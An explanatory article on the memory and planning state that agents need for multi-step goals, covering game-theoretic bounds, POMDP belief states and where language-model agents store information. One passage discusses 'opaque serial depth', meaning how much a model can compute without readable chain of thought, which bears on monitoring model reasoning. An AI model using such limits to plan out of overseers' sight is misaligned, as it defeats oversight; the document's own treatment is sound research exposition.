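# How much memory and planning state AI agents need for multi-step goals, and how to measure it

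## What does it mean for an agent to need memory?

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal, usually over many steps. Its memory is the information it carries from one step to the next. Some goals require no memory. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room near 20 degrees by switching the heating on or off based only on the current temperature. Other goals are impossible without memory, and theorists have worked out how much is enough for many of them. These results have become practically relevant because developers now build agents out of language models, which are programs that produce text one fragment at a time and hold information in several different places, only some of which a person can read.

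### Histories and strategies

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) uses the definition from the most widely used AI textbook, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This includes both thermostats and robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, uses a narrower definition written with today's software in mind. It defines agents as systems that carry out complex tasks, use tools and pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

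The environment is everything outside the agent that can affect it or that its actions can affect. An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at one step, such as a temperature reading or the output of a command. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. For a program that repairs code, the history contains every file the program opened, every command it ran and every error message it received. A goal is a condition on how the whole run turns out, such as "the tests pass" or "the car never hits anyone".

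A strategy, also called a policy, is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Mayr and Munday, 2022) defines it as a function from histories to probability distributions over next moves, so the choice of move may be random. This definition doesn't limit memory, so a strategy could give a different action for each of infinitely many histories, and an agent following it would have to tell them all apart.

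Most useful strategies treat some histories as equivalent. If the agent would behave the same way after two histories, whatever happens next, it has no reason to distinguish them. Each group of equivalent histories is one of the strategy's memory states. Storing one of N memory states takes log2 N bits, so an agent that must distinguish eight situations needs three bits. Such a strategy has two parts. An action rule chooses an action based on the current memory state and the latest observation, and an update rule produces a new memory state from the old one and the latest events. If the number of memory states is fixed, theorists call the result a finite-state controller. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes agents built on language models in the same two parts, and stresses that the update should do more than add a line to a log. A good update also summarises, resolves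 contradictions and deletes entries. The update is also a weak point, since one bad entry can mislead the agent for many steps.

The current observation is enough to act on when it shows everything about the world that affects what can happen next, and when success doesn't depend on past events that left no visible trace. Chess comes close. The board shows a player nearly everything, but not whether the king has moved and come back, which affects the right to castle. Mayr and Munday note that if an agent can see the whole state of a world with finitely many states, and its goal is to keep returning to certain good states forever, a strategy with no memory does as well as any other.

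### Requirement, capacity and use

Suppose someone has to take exactly one pill a day from an opaque bottle in the kitchen. She goes there three times a day, and nothing in the room distinguishes one visit from another. To decide whether to take a pill, she only needs to remember whether she has already taken one that day. Two memory states are enough, "taken" and "not yet", if she resets to "not yet" when she wakes up. The *memory requirement* of this goal, the least memory with which some strategy can achieve it, is one bit.

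That figure depends on the goal, the environment and the required success rate. If the bottle is replaced by a box with a compartment for each weekday, and a calendar hangs above it, the requirement falls to zero, because the person can see whether today's compartment is empty. Accepting a lower success rate also reduces the requirement. With the bottle, a person who remembers nothing and takes a pill with probability one third at each of the three daily visits gets exactly one pill on four days in nine (3 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), and no other fixed probability does better. The goal therefore requires no memory if a success rate of about 44% is enough, but the full bit if the person must succeed every day.

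*Memory capacity* is the most a person can hold and later use, which is far more than one bit. It is a property of the person, not of the goal. *Memory use* is the remembered information her behaviour depends on. She might decide whether to take her pill by recalling the whole morning, including the glass of water, what was on the radio and whether the cat was already out. Her decision then depends on much more than one bit, and misremembering the radio can lead her to take a second pill. Her neighbour has an equally good memory but considers only whether the pill is "taken" or "not yet".

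If an agent reaches its goal at the stated rate, its memory use can fall anywhere from the requirement to its capacity. So when an agent succeeds while consulting an enormous log, we learn only that the log was sufficient. Finding the requirement takes both an upper and a lower bound. Mayr and Munday use "upper bound" for a result that a certain amount or type of memory suffices for a good strategy, and "lower bound" for a result that it does not. The type can matter as well as the amount, and their list runs from no memory through finite memory and a step counter alone (a clock that records how many moves have gone by) to unlimited memory.

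### Facts, plans and steps of reasoning

An agent uses memory to store both records of the past, such as "I have taken the pill", and planning state, which is information about intended actions, such as "I will take it at lunch". The difference matters to someone who wants to know what the agent is going to do.

DeChant and Du both apply psychologists' categories of memory to machines. Episodic memory is of particular events, semantic memory is of facts, and procedural memory is of how to do things. In Du's examples, a time-stamped record of something a simulated character saw is episodic, and "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is semantic. The clearest example of procedural memory is in Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and saves each working routine as runnable code. A saved routine resembles a plan, and Du's category includes executable plans, but a routine for building a furnace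 does not commit the agent to building one. Planning state records such commitments. Memory and planning state do affect each other. DeChant cites theories that people assemble plans from pieces of remembered episodes, and he expects agents with good episodic memory to plan better for the same reason.

An agent can also act coherently without a stored plan by working the plan out again at every step. A driver with a map, for example, doesn't have to remember her route, because at each junction she can find the best way from where she is and take the first turn. This takes less memory but more computation, so the number of computing steps that depend on one another also matters, as a separate quantity from memory.

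A shopping list of 200 items is a lot to remember, but 200 helpers could fetch everything at once. If you have a row of twenty locked boxes, each holding the key to the next, you only need to keep one key at a time, but you have to open the boxes in order, so helpers are no use. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes the same distinction for neural networks. If every elementary operation had its own processor, a network could do all its independent operations at the same time, and only the longest chain of dependent operations would determine how long it took. A language model does a lot of work in parallel, but the chain available to it between one readable output and the next has a limited length, which the paper calls "opaque serial depth". A model could therefore have room for every fact a goal requires and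 still be unable, without writing anything down, to work out what to do with them.

### Where a language-model agent keeps information

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network with many stacked layers. In one forward pass, the model runs the text so far through its layers and produces one next token. The software adds that token to the text and starts the next forward pass.

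During a pass, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for the token it is processing. Layers also use attention to let a token draw on earlier ones. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that a token's query represents the information it needs, another token's key represents what that token has to offer, and its value represents the content it contributes. Keys and values for past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of CodeLlama-2 7B, a small model by current standards, which at 100,000 tokens needs 50 GB for its KV cache and 14 GB for the model itself.

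The cache is large, but it cannot carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. A later forward pass can only read what earlier passes computed at the same layer and build on it in higher layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a transformer, only written text can carry a result back. The model has to write the result as a token, which the next pass reads at its first layer. Reasoning that a model writes out this way before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought.

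The scaffold is the software around the model that turns a text predictor into an agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as mediating between the model and the outside world and structuring the model's reasoning and planning. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" more narrowly, for assembling the agent before the first prompt, and calls the software that runs it afterwards the "harness". The International AI Safety Report uses the term more broadly, to cover the tools (including memory) and all the code that connects them to the model. The broader sense is more useful for questions about memory because the software that runs the agent controls what text the model gets at each step.

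That control is considerable. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that the application usually reassembles the instructions, tool descriptions and entire message history for every call to the model, and the model's side keeps nothing between calls. Providers have since changed this slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe a feature, in beta since November 2, that keeps a conversation on the company's servers so that the application sends only what is new, but an idle conversation expires after five minutes.

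All of this text has to fit into the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at one time. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for others. The model's own output, including its written reasoning, counts towards the limit. The page also describes "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the window fills, so a model may be able to use much less text than its window can hold.

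| Place | What it holds | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts and skills from training | Until someone retrains or edits the model | No, they are bare numbers |
| Activations within a forward pass | Intermediate results for the token in hand | One pass, except for the keys and values that go into the cache | Not directly |
| KV cache | Keys and values for all earlier tokens, at every layer | During generation, and on some services for minutes or an hour longer | Not directly, though the text behind it is readable |
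| Written chain of thought | Reasoning in words, often including a plan | Until the scaffold or the provider drops it | Usually, unless the provider withholds it |
| Context window | Instructions, messages, tool results, written reasoning | As long as the scaffold keeps sending the text | Yes, for whoever has the log |
| External memory | Notes, files, database records, saved code | Across sessions, until someone deletes it | Yes if it is text, no if it is stored activations |

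The rows overlap. Chain of thought occupies part of the context window, and the KV cache is computed from the text in that window. If the cache is lost, the software can recompute it from the text, which takes time but loses no information. Anthropic's *Learn about Claude* lists cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour for repeated prompts. Surveys also name these places differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) uses "parametric memory" only for what is in the weights, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) also includes activations and the KV cache.

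Written reasoning is the least settled row. If a model writes a plan while reasoning about its first reply, whether the plan is still available for the second depends on the product. By default, Anthropic keeps earlier reasoning in the context window for its newer models and removes it for older ones. According to the Anthropic release notes, moving a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to any model outside the 5.2 generation also drops the reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced. Written reasoning also isn't always visible outside the company. With Claude Haiku 5.5, customers get no reasoning text unless they ask for a summary.

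Even text in full view may be hard to follow. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a deliberately permissive standard for which points in a model's computation should count as readable. Ordinary chain of thought qualifies even if later training has made it illegible in practice, but a model that passes raw activations from one step to the next in place of words does not. A model can therefore meet the standard because of its design even if a person reading a particular plan would not understand it.

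External memory lasts longer than everything else in the table except the weights. Du gives the example of a debugging assistant that works on one large codebase for a week. Without notes, it rereads the same introductory file every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. DeChant doubts that a big enough context window would make notes unnecessary, because reprocessing an entire history at every step is wasteful, agents may eventually run for decades, and very long inputs may continue to degrade performance. Services now cache repeated text, which weakens the first objection somewhat, but the other two still seem right.

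People who test models for dangerous capabilities care about limits on memory, and on how much a model can plan without writing, because they also limit the goals an agent can pursue. A scaffold can lift these limits without changing the model. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), changes to the scaffold alone raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments. The better-scoring scaffolds also used more computation, which may account for part of the gain.

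## How much memory does a goal require when the agent can see everything?

An agent that sees the complete present state of the world still can't see the past, so some goals require memory. Most of the theory models this case as a game on a map with finitely many positions. At each step, the agent, an opponent or chance decides which position comes next. The opponent stands for whatever the agent can't control, so a strategy that beats every opponent works even in the worst case.

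In *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games*, Fijalkow and Horn (2010) measure the size of a strategy by its number of memory states, N. They don't count the length of the rules for choosing actions and updating memory. If N is 1, the strategy is memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current position.

### One target

Suppose the agent only has to reach one place, and chance decides some of the moves. The best achievable probability of getting there depends only on the agent's current position, because the route it took doesn't affect what can happen next. An action that is best on the first visit to a position is therefore still best on every later visit, and a fixed list with one action per position does as well as any strategy. Standing still ties with moving if the target stays reachable, but an agent that always stood still would never arrive. So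 when several actions tie for best, the list should name one that has some chance of bringing the agent closer to the target.

When the agent faces an opponent, *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) builds the list of winning positions in layers. Layer zero is the target. Layer one adds every position from which the agent can step onto the target, and every position from which the opponent can't avoid stepping onto it. Layer two adds the positions that lead into layer one in the same way, and so on until there are no new positions to add. From layer five, the agent can always ensure that the next move leads to layer four, so it can reach the target within five steps. If the agent starts outside all the layers, the opponent can keep it from the target forever.

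### Three rooms

Suppose an agent has to collect a signature in each of three rooms, A, B and C, and then hand in the sheet at a desk. The three rooms and the desk are all reached from the same hall. The hall looks the same each time the agent returns, and the sheet is in a closed folder, so the agent can't see which signatures it has. In the theorists' model, the hall is a single state, and the signatures collected so far are part of the history.

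If the agent can choose the order, it needs four memory states, or two bits: "A next", "B next", "C next" and "desk next". A machine with fixed rules can't do it with fewer, because it has to leave the same hall through four different doors and each memory state leads it through only one of them. There are eight possible combinations of signatures, from none to all three, but the agent never has to deal with "B but not A", because it always visits A before B. The agent would need no memory in a layout where A opened into B, B into C and C onto the desk, because its position would show what to do next.

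Suppose instead that a dispatcher calls out the rooms in any order, as often as he likes, and promises only that each room will come up at least once before the office closes and someone collects the sheet. At each call the agent can get the signature or decline. A second signature from the same room makes the sheet void, and a room that the agent declines may never come up again. The agent therefore has to accept the first call to each room and decline all later ones. To do this it must remember exactly which rooms it has done, which takes eight memory states, or three bits. An agent that must succeed every time still needs eight states if a die roll decides each call and the office may close at any time after every room has come up, because any sequence of calls might occur.

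The penalties matter here, because an opponent who only interferes with the agent's route doesn't have this effect. Bose and colleagues prove that k memory states are enough, whatever the opponent does, if each of the k targets is a single place and the agent can guarantee visiting them all. Suppose there are two targets, A and B, and in some run the agent reaches A first. From A, it must still be able to force a visit to B. So it can always go to A first and then to B. If the opponent forces it through B on the way to A, it can still force another visit to B afterwards. It only has to remember which target it is heading for. The requirement grows faster only if the right action depends on exactly which things the agent has already done.

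If the agent can see the signed sheet, it needs no memory even with the dispatcher. It accepts the room he calls if that room's box is empty. *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) makes the same change mathematically and calls it the "goal unfolding". Each position gets one yes-or-no entry per target, showing whether the agent has been there. To visit all the targets, the agent then only has to reach a position where every entry is yes, which needs no memory. An agent that ticked off the rooms in a notebook would get the same benefit, so notes make memory harder to measure.

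| Version of the task | 3 rooms | 20 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses the order | 4 states, 2 bits | 21 states, 5 bits |
| A dispatcher calls the rooms | 8 states, 3 bits | 1,048,576 states, 20 bits |
| The signed sheet is in view | 1 state, 0 bits | 1 state, 0 bits |

### A million states in twenty bits

With the dispatcher, each extra room doubles the number of memory states, so theorists say that the memory is exponential in the number of targets. But each extra room adds only one bit of storage. Twenty rooms give about a million states, and recording the current one takes 20 bits, less than a computer uses for three letters of plain text. A table listing the right answer for every memory state and every possible call would have about 21 million entries, but the rule "accept if there is no tick, then add a tick" covers all of them.

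*How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?* (Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz, 1997) gives a more extreme case. In each round of an endless game, an opponent names one of n items and the agent replies with a number from 1 to n. The agent wins if the largest number it says infinitely often equals the number of items the opponent names infinitely often.

The agent can win by keeping a list of the items, with the most recently named at the top. When the opponent names an item, the agent replies with its place in the list and moves it to the top. Items he stops naming sink to the bottom. If he keeps naming only five items, those five end up in the top five places. The one in fifth place stays there until he names it, so the agent keeps saying "five" and eventually never says anything higher. A list of n items can be in n! different orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and Dziembowski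 and colleagues prove that no winning strategy has fewer memory states than that. For 20 items that is about 2.4 × 10^18 states, but the agent needs only 62 bits, less than eight bytes, to record which one it is in.

Dziembowski and colleagues wanted to generate programs automatically from descriptions of what they should do, but worried that the programs would be impossibly big. They therefore split a strategy into small machines that run side by side. For the list game, each place in the list has its own machine to store it, another machine coordinates them, and the size of each machine grows only in proportion to n. They show that this approach must fail for some games, but constructing such a game would solve a major open problem in the theory of computation. A goal that provably needs exponentially many memory states may therefore still be within an agent's reach, which is easier to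 judge after converting the number of states to bits.

### Which histories need separate memory states

The minimum memory depends on which histories the agent has to tell apart. In the late 1950s, John Myhill and Anil Nerode answered the corresponding question for automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. Two beginnings of a string can share a state if exactly the same endings make both acceptable, so the smallest machine has one state for each group of beginnings that can share. Ehud Kalai and William Stanford applied the same idea to repeated games in 1988. After each possible history, a strategy has a rule for the rest of the game, and it needs one memory state for each distinct rule. For example, "tit for tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It needs two states because, after any history, the rest of the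 strategy is either "cooperate now, then copy" or "defect now, then copy".

These results count the states of a given strategy, or of a machine for a given set of strings, but a goal can usually be achieved by several strategies. Two histories that end in the same position can share a memory state if a single plan for the rest of the run would succeed after both. To prove that a goal requires at least N states, it is enough to find N histories that end in the same position, no two of which can share a plan, provided that each history can occur under every successful strategy. Without that condition, the test can overstate the memory required. For example, if an agent must pick a red or a blue door and later pick the same colour again, the two histories can't share a plan, but an agent that always picks red needs no memory. The dispatcher's office has eight histories that pass the test, because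 the dispatcher can bring about any set of signatures by calling just those rooms. If two histories leave the agent with different sets of signatures, the agent has done some room in one history but not in the other. If the dispatcher calls that room next, the agent has to decline after the first history and accept after the second.

Fijalkow and Horn prove their lower bound with a slightly different game, taken from earlier work. In the office version, the dispatcher calls a room, and the agent either gets that room's signature and waits for the next call, or ends the run and receives every signature except that room's. The agent wins by ending the run the first time a room is called twice. With k rooms this takes 2^k − 1 memory states, one fewer than before, because the agent has already won once it has every signature, and nothing afterwards matters.

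The proof that fewer memory states are not enough starts by listing, for each memory state, the rooms at which the agent would end the run. If there are too few memory states, some incomplete set of rooms, X, matches none of these lists. The dispatcher can then always call a room that is in X or on the agent's current list, but not both. If the room is in X, the agent carries on, and if this continues forever it loses because it never gets a signature from outside X. If the room is on the list, the agent loses because it ends the run without a signature from a room it has never visited. The map for this game has only 3k + 1 positions, so a goal can require a very large number of memory states even in a small world.

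An opponent who wants to stop the agent from visiting all k targets needs less memory than the agent does. If he can prevent the agent from finishing after it has visited A and B, the same plan works if it has visited only A, so he can use one memory state for both cases. Fijalkow and Horn show that he needs at most as many memory states as there are ways to choose half of the k targets (rounded down). With 20 targets, that is 184,756 states compared with the agent's 1,048,575, which saves only two bits.

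### Limits on recall

A limit on memory states differs from a limit on recall, which lets a strategy use only the last few rounds. The agent in the dispatcher's office needs only three bits of memory, but no finite window of recent calls is enough. The dispatcher can call A once, then B until A has dropped out of the window, and then A again. An agent that sees only the window can't tell whether it has already been to A.

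Remembering the last few rounds of a game can take more memory than a strategy needs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, so each round has four possible outcomes. The last ten rounds could have gone in 1,048,576 ways, so storing them takes 20 bits. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, needs only one bit. Software that keeps only the latest messages limits how far back an agent can recall, so the agent can fail at a task that needs hardly any memory if the one relevant fact was in an older message.

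Some results about repeated games don't require unlimited memory. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents end up close to an equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. The paper lets each agent's choice depend on the whole history but also allows strategies with bounded memory.

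### Several goals at once

An agent visiting k targets against an opponent never needs more than 2^k − 1 memory states. Some maps require that many, but many require far fewer, such as the office with a free choice of order. The number depends largely on whether the agent can meet a target in more than one place. Bose and colleagues describe a game in which two places count for each target. The targets come in pairs, and the opponent picks which one of each pair the agent gets. The agent must later collect the other one from each pair, so it has to remember all of the opponent's choices. For k targets, this takes 2^(k/2 + 1) − 1 memory states if k is even. With 20 targets, that is 2,047 states, or 11 bits.

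Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove (2022) note that memoryless strategies are usually not enough when simple goals are combined. This is also true when chance is the only source of uncertainty. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier result that visiting several targets under chance can require memory exponential in the number of targets. In the paper's own small example, which has two targets, an agent without memory or random choices can either reach each target with probability 0.7, or reach one with probability 1 and never reach the other. With a single bit of memory, which records whether it has visited a particular junction before, the agent can reach the first target with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.8.

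Memory can improve the success rate, so an engineer may want to know how high a rate is possible with only a little memory. Delgrange and colleagues let the user set the number of memory states, K. They combine every position with every memory state to make a larger map, then look for the best memoryless strategies on it. These are the best strategies on the original map that use at most K memory states.

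The amount of memory needed also depends on what counts as success. Suppose an agent has 20 goals and only needs some chance of achieving each one. Graf and colleagues point out that the agent can pick one goal at random at the start and pursue only that. It has to remember which goal it picked and whatever that goal requires, but not which of the 20 it has achieved.

Some goals never finish, such as a guard's goal of visiting rooms A, B and C over and over. Three memory states are enough for her, "A next", "B next" and "C next". For all goals where success depends only on which events keep recurring, Dziembowski and colleagues found the exact number of memory states needed in the worst case. Their method builds a tree of sets of events, with the set of all events at the top. A set is a success if the run would succeed when exactly those events kept recurring, and a failure otherwise. Below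 each set are its largest subsets with the opposite outcome. Each set with nothing below it counts as one. Every other success gets the sum of the counts directly below it, while every other failure gets only the largest of them. The count at the top is the number of memory states. For the guard, {A, B, C} is a success, and below it are the failures {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, which contain no successes. Each counts as one, so she needs at most three states on any map.

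### Step counters and unlimited memory

For some goals, no fixed number of memory states is enough. Suppose a bell rings any number of times and then a light comes on, and the agent has to knock as many times as the bell rang. Each number of rings requires a different response, so the agent needs a counter with no upper limit. The counter's size grows slowly, and counting to a million takes only 20 bits. In this literature, "infinite memory" means that nobody can set a limit in advance, even though the agent only ever stores a finite amount.

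A step counter is useful for goals with a deadline. An agent on a riverbank with 90 of its 100 steps left might walk to the bridge, while one with three steps left should try to wade across. If the agent can't see a clock, it has to count its steps, and counting to 100 takes seven bits.

Mayr and Munday study worlds with infinitely many positions, which can model programs whose queues or counters can grow without limit. One of their goals is to receive a payoff of zero or more infinitely often. Such a world may have no best strategy, only strategies that get closer and closer to the best possible probability of success. To get close, the agent can need a step counter plus one extra bit of memory. A step counter alone may not be enough, and finite memory alone may not be either, even if the agent makes random choices. If a best strategy does exist, the agent can carry one out with only a step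 counter.

If the goal is for negative payoffs to eventually stop, an agent needs no memory as long as each position leads to only finitely many others. If some positions lead to infinitely many, the agent may need a step counter, which no finite memory can replace.

### Random choice in place of memory

In the pill example, a person with no memory did better by deciding at random than by following any fixed rule. Random choice also works in the three-room example if the agent can choose the order and extra visits do no harm. An agent with no memory picks a door at random each time it is in the hall. If it only has to visit all three rooms, it is certain to do so eventually, taking 5.5 visits on average instead of three.

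The desk is harder, because an agent with no memory can't tell when the sheet is complete, but it can choose the desk rarely. If it picks the desk one time in a hundred and otherwise chooses evenly among the rooms, it hands in a complete sheet about 95% of the time (0.99 × 0.66/0.67 × 0.33/0.34), but it makes 100 trips on average instead of four. If it picks the desk one time in a thousand, the success rate is above 99% and the average is 1,000 trips. The success rate can get arbitrarily close to 100% but never reach it. So the task may require no memory if the test allows unlimited time and accepts occasional failures, but it does require memory if the test allows only four trips.

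Randomness also lets the guard work without memory. If she picks her next room at random each time, she will keep returning to all three with probability one. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) shows that this works for every goal that stays satisfied when additional events recur. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (2009) gives the exact condition in terms of the tree of successes and failures, and shows that for each goal of this type at least one of the two players saves no memory by randomising. In Mayr and Munday's first problem, random choices can replace even the step counter, provided a best strategy exists.

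Randomness doesn't help in the dispatcher's office if the agent must succeed every time. Suppose two different sets of signatures could both lead, with some probability, to the same memory state. The agent would then have to always accept some call after one set and always decline it after the other, which it can't do from a single memory state.

The update rule can also be random. For example, an agent can toss a coin once, remember the result and follow one of two plans from then on. In *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015) consider an investor who wants the highest long-run average profit but also a 95% chance of not making a loss. Problems of this kind can require both memory and randomness. They also find that if the update rule isn't random, the amount of memory needed can depend on the environment.

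Delgrange and colleagues give practical reasons to avoid random strategies. Such strategies are hard to debug because runs aren't reproducible, and people often dislike them in medicine. Randomness is harder to avoid in language-model agents because the software normally picks each token partly at random. Kang points out that these agents produce a distribution over actions and don't reliably choose the best one. An evaluator who wants to show that a task requires memory therefore has to consider what an agent could achieve by trying things at random.

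### Finding the minimum

The minimum was easy to find by hand for the dispatcher's office, but it is hard to find in general. One reason is that one plan may suit histories 1 and 2, and another may suit 2 and 3, while no plan suits both 1 and 3. History 2 can then share a memory state with either 1 or 3, but not both, and the choice affects which other histories can share states.

Even deciding whether the agent can succeed may be hard. Bose and colleagues prove that this question is PSPACE-complete when the agent has several targets and an opponent. That makes it one of the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though solving it may take an enormous amount of time. It is just as hard when only three places count for each target, but there is a fast method when only one does. For targets with several places each, Bose and colleagues give an algorithm that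 takes twice as long with each extra target, so it remains practical when there are few targets.

Delgrange and colleagues study settings with chance but no opponent. They find that deciding whether an agent can meet its goals with no memory and no random choices is NP-complete, even for two goals. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Finding the minimum memory is at least as hard, because it would also settle whether the agent needs any.

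The proof builds an environment around an arithmetic puzzle, which is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Suppose the agent is placed at random in one of four rooms, with probabilities 3/21, 5/21, 6/21 and 7/21. Each room has a left and a right exit, and the agent must leave by the left with probability at least 12/21 and by the right with probability at least 9/21. If it can't choose randomly, it must find rooms whose numerators add up to 12, such as the second and fourth, and go left only in those. This is easy with four rooms but may be infeasible with hundreds of rooms and large numbers. An agent that can choose randomly meets both requirements by going left with probability 12/21 in every room.

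A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. Delgrange and colleagues tested their program on 13 benchmark problems, many with more than 10^10,000 possible memoryless strategies. It found good approximations to the best trade-offs between goals for models with tens of thousands of positions.

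## How does hidden information change the requirement?

Many agents can't observe everything about their current situation. A program that repairs code doesn't know which line contains the bug, and a robot in an office building may not know which floor it is on. Hidden information can make memory necessary even for reaching a single target, which requires no memory when the agent can observe everything.

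*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that has a map of the corridors but sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a corridor for a corner. If it reacts only to what it currently sees, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing actions at random helps somewhat, because it gets the robot out of loops. To do well, the robot has to combine the map with its memory of past moves and observations.

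### Belief states

The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of sets of world states, actions and observations, along with three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′. O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent then observes o. R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

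The agent can't see s, but it can work out how likely each state is, given everything it has observed and done. This probability distribution is its belief state, b. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action has taken the world to s′, before the agent considers its observation, o. Multiplying by O gives more weight to states in which o was likely. Dividing by the overall probability of o makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

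Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. It moves the intended way 90% of the time and the opposite way otherwise. If a wall blocks it, it stays put. At first it is equally likely to be on square 1, 2 or 4.

Suppose the agent tries to move east and doesn't see the goal. It could be on square 2 only if it started on square 1 and the move worked, which has probability 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. It could be on square 4 only if it started there and hit the wall, which also has probability 0.3. It could be on square 1 if the move failed from square 1 or 2, which has a total probability of 0.067. The remaining 0.333 was the probability of being on the goal, which the agent has now ruled out. Dividing the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.667,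 gives 0.1 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4.

If the agent tries east again and still doesn't see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. Moving west now gives it a 68% chance of reaching the goal at once, compared with 22% for moving east. The agent can't tell from what it sees that it should turn around, so it needs to remember that it has already tried east.

### Why the belief state is enough

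An agent that knows its belief state gains nothing from remembering anything else. Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief, and the agent follows the same plan after each. The chance of each next observation and the expected reward depend only on the belief, the action and the rules of the world, so they are the same after both histories. If the agent then makes the same observation, the formula gives the same new belief, and the argument repeats at the next step. Every plan therefore has the same expected reward from then on after both histories, and a plan that is best after one is best after the other.

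This turns a POMDP into a process the agent can fully observe, with belief states as the positions. The argument requires the hidden state to include everything that affects the reward. In the dispatcher's office from the previous section, it would have to include which signatures the agent has collected.

Remembering only the most likely state is not always enough. A robot that is 99% sure it is on the fourth floor should walk to its destination, while one that is 51% sure might do better to read a sign first. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the POMDP doesn't separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, because most actions do both. For example, asking for directions also takes time, and a robot that crashes into a wall learns it was in a dead end.

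A belief state can also contain far more than the agent needs. With 20 hidden yes-or-no facts there are 2^20 possible world states, so a full belief state is a list of about a million probabilities. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller (1999) note that agents can't feasibly compute or store full belief states for large problems, but in many settings can keep a fairly close approximation. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) describes a widely known planner, POMCP, that stores sampled world states instead of exact probabilities.

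### One bit for 1,500 steps

The T-maze requires an agent to remember very little. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which the agent learns at the first step whether the reward is at the upper or lower exit. It then walks down a long corridor to a junction and has to turn up or down. Nothing in the corridor or at the junction shows which direction is correct.

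An agent that remembers the cue always finds the reward, while one that doesn't can only give each exit a 50% chance at the junction, so it finds the reward half the time. Choosing randomly doesn't help here, because an agent that goes up with probability p succeeds with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 for any p.

The agent needs two memory states, "up" and "down", or one bit, whether the corridor takes five steps or 1,500. In a longer corridor, it only has to keep that bit for longer. It needs more bits when there are more exits to tell apart. With 1,024 exits, it would need ten bits, even in a five-step corridor.

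A perfect machine needs no extra memory to keep a bit for longer. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (1999) notes that a strategy with finitely many memory states can remember events arbitrarily far in the past. But an imperfect machine is more likely to lose the bit the longer it has to keep it. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the bit at each step, and guesses once the bit is lost, it finds the reward 98% of the time after 50 steps but only 61% after 1,500.

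Authors also count memory states differently. In some finite-state controllers, each memory state has one fixed action, so the T-maze needs four: "walk on, then up", "walk on, then down", "turn up" and "turn down". *My Brain is Full* (1999) contrasts these controllers with "free finite memory policies", which tie actions less tightly to memory. If the action can also depend on the latest observation, as in the definition used here, two memory states are enough.

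### A lower bound from compression

The argument that the T-maze takes at least one bit extends to larger amounts of memory. Suppose that by some step the agent may have had any of 2^k different pasts, and that for any two of them, some sequence of later observations could follow either one but would at some point require a different action depending on which past occurred. An agent that must never fail then has to carry at least k bits forward from that step.

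To see why, suppose m is less than k. The m bits have 2^m possible settings, which is fewer than the number of pasts, so at least two pasts leave the agent with the same setting. Suppose also that the later observations are the ones after which these two pasts call for different actions. The agent has the same memory and sees the same things in both cases, so it behaves the same way in both and must fail in at least one. If it chooses at random, it has some chance of failing in at least one.

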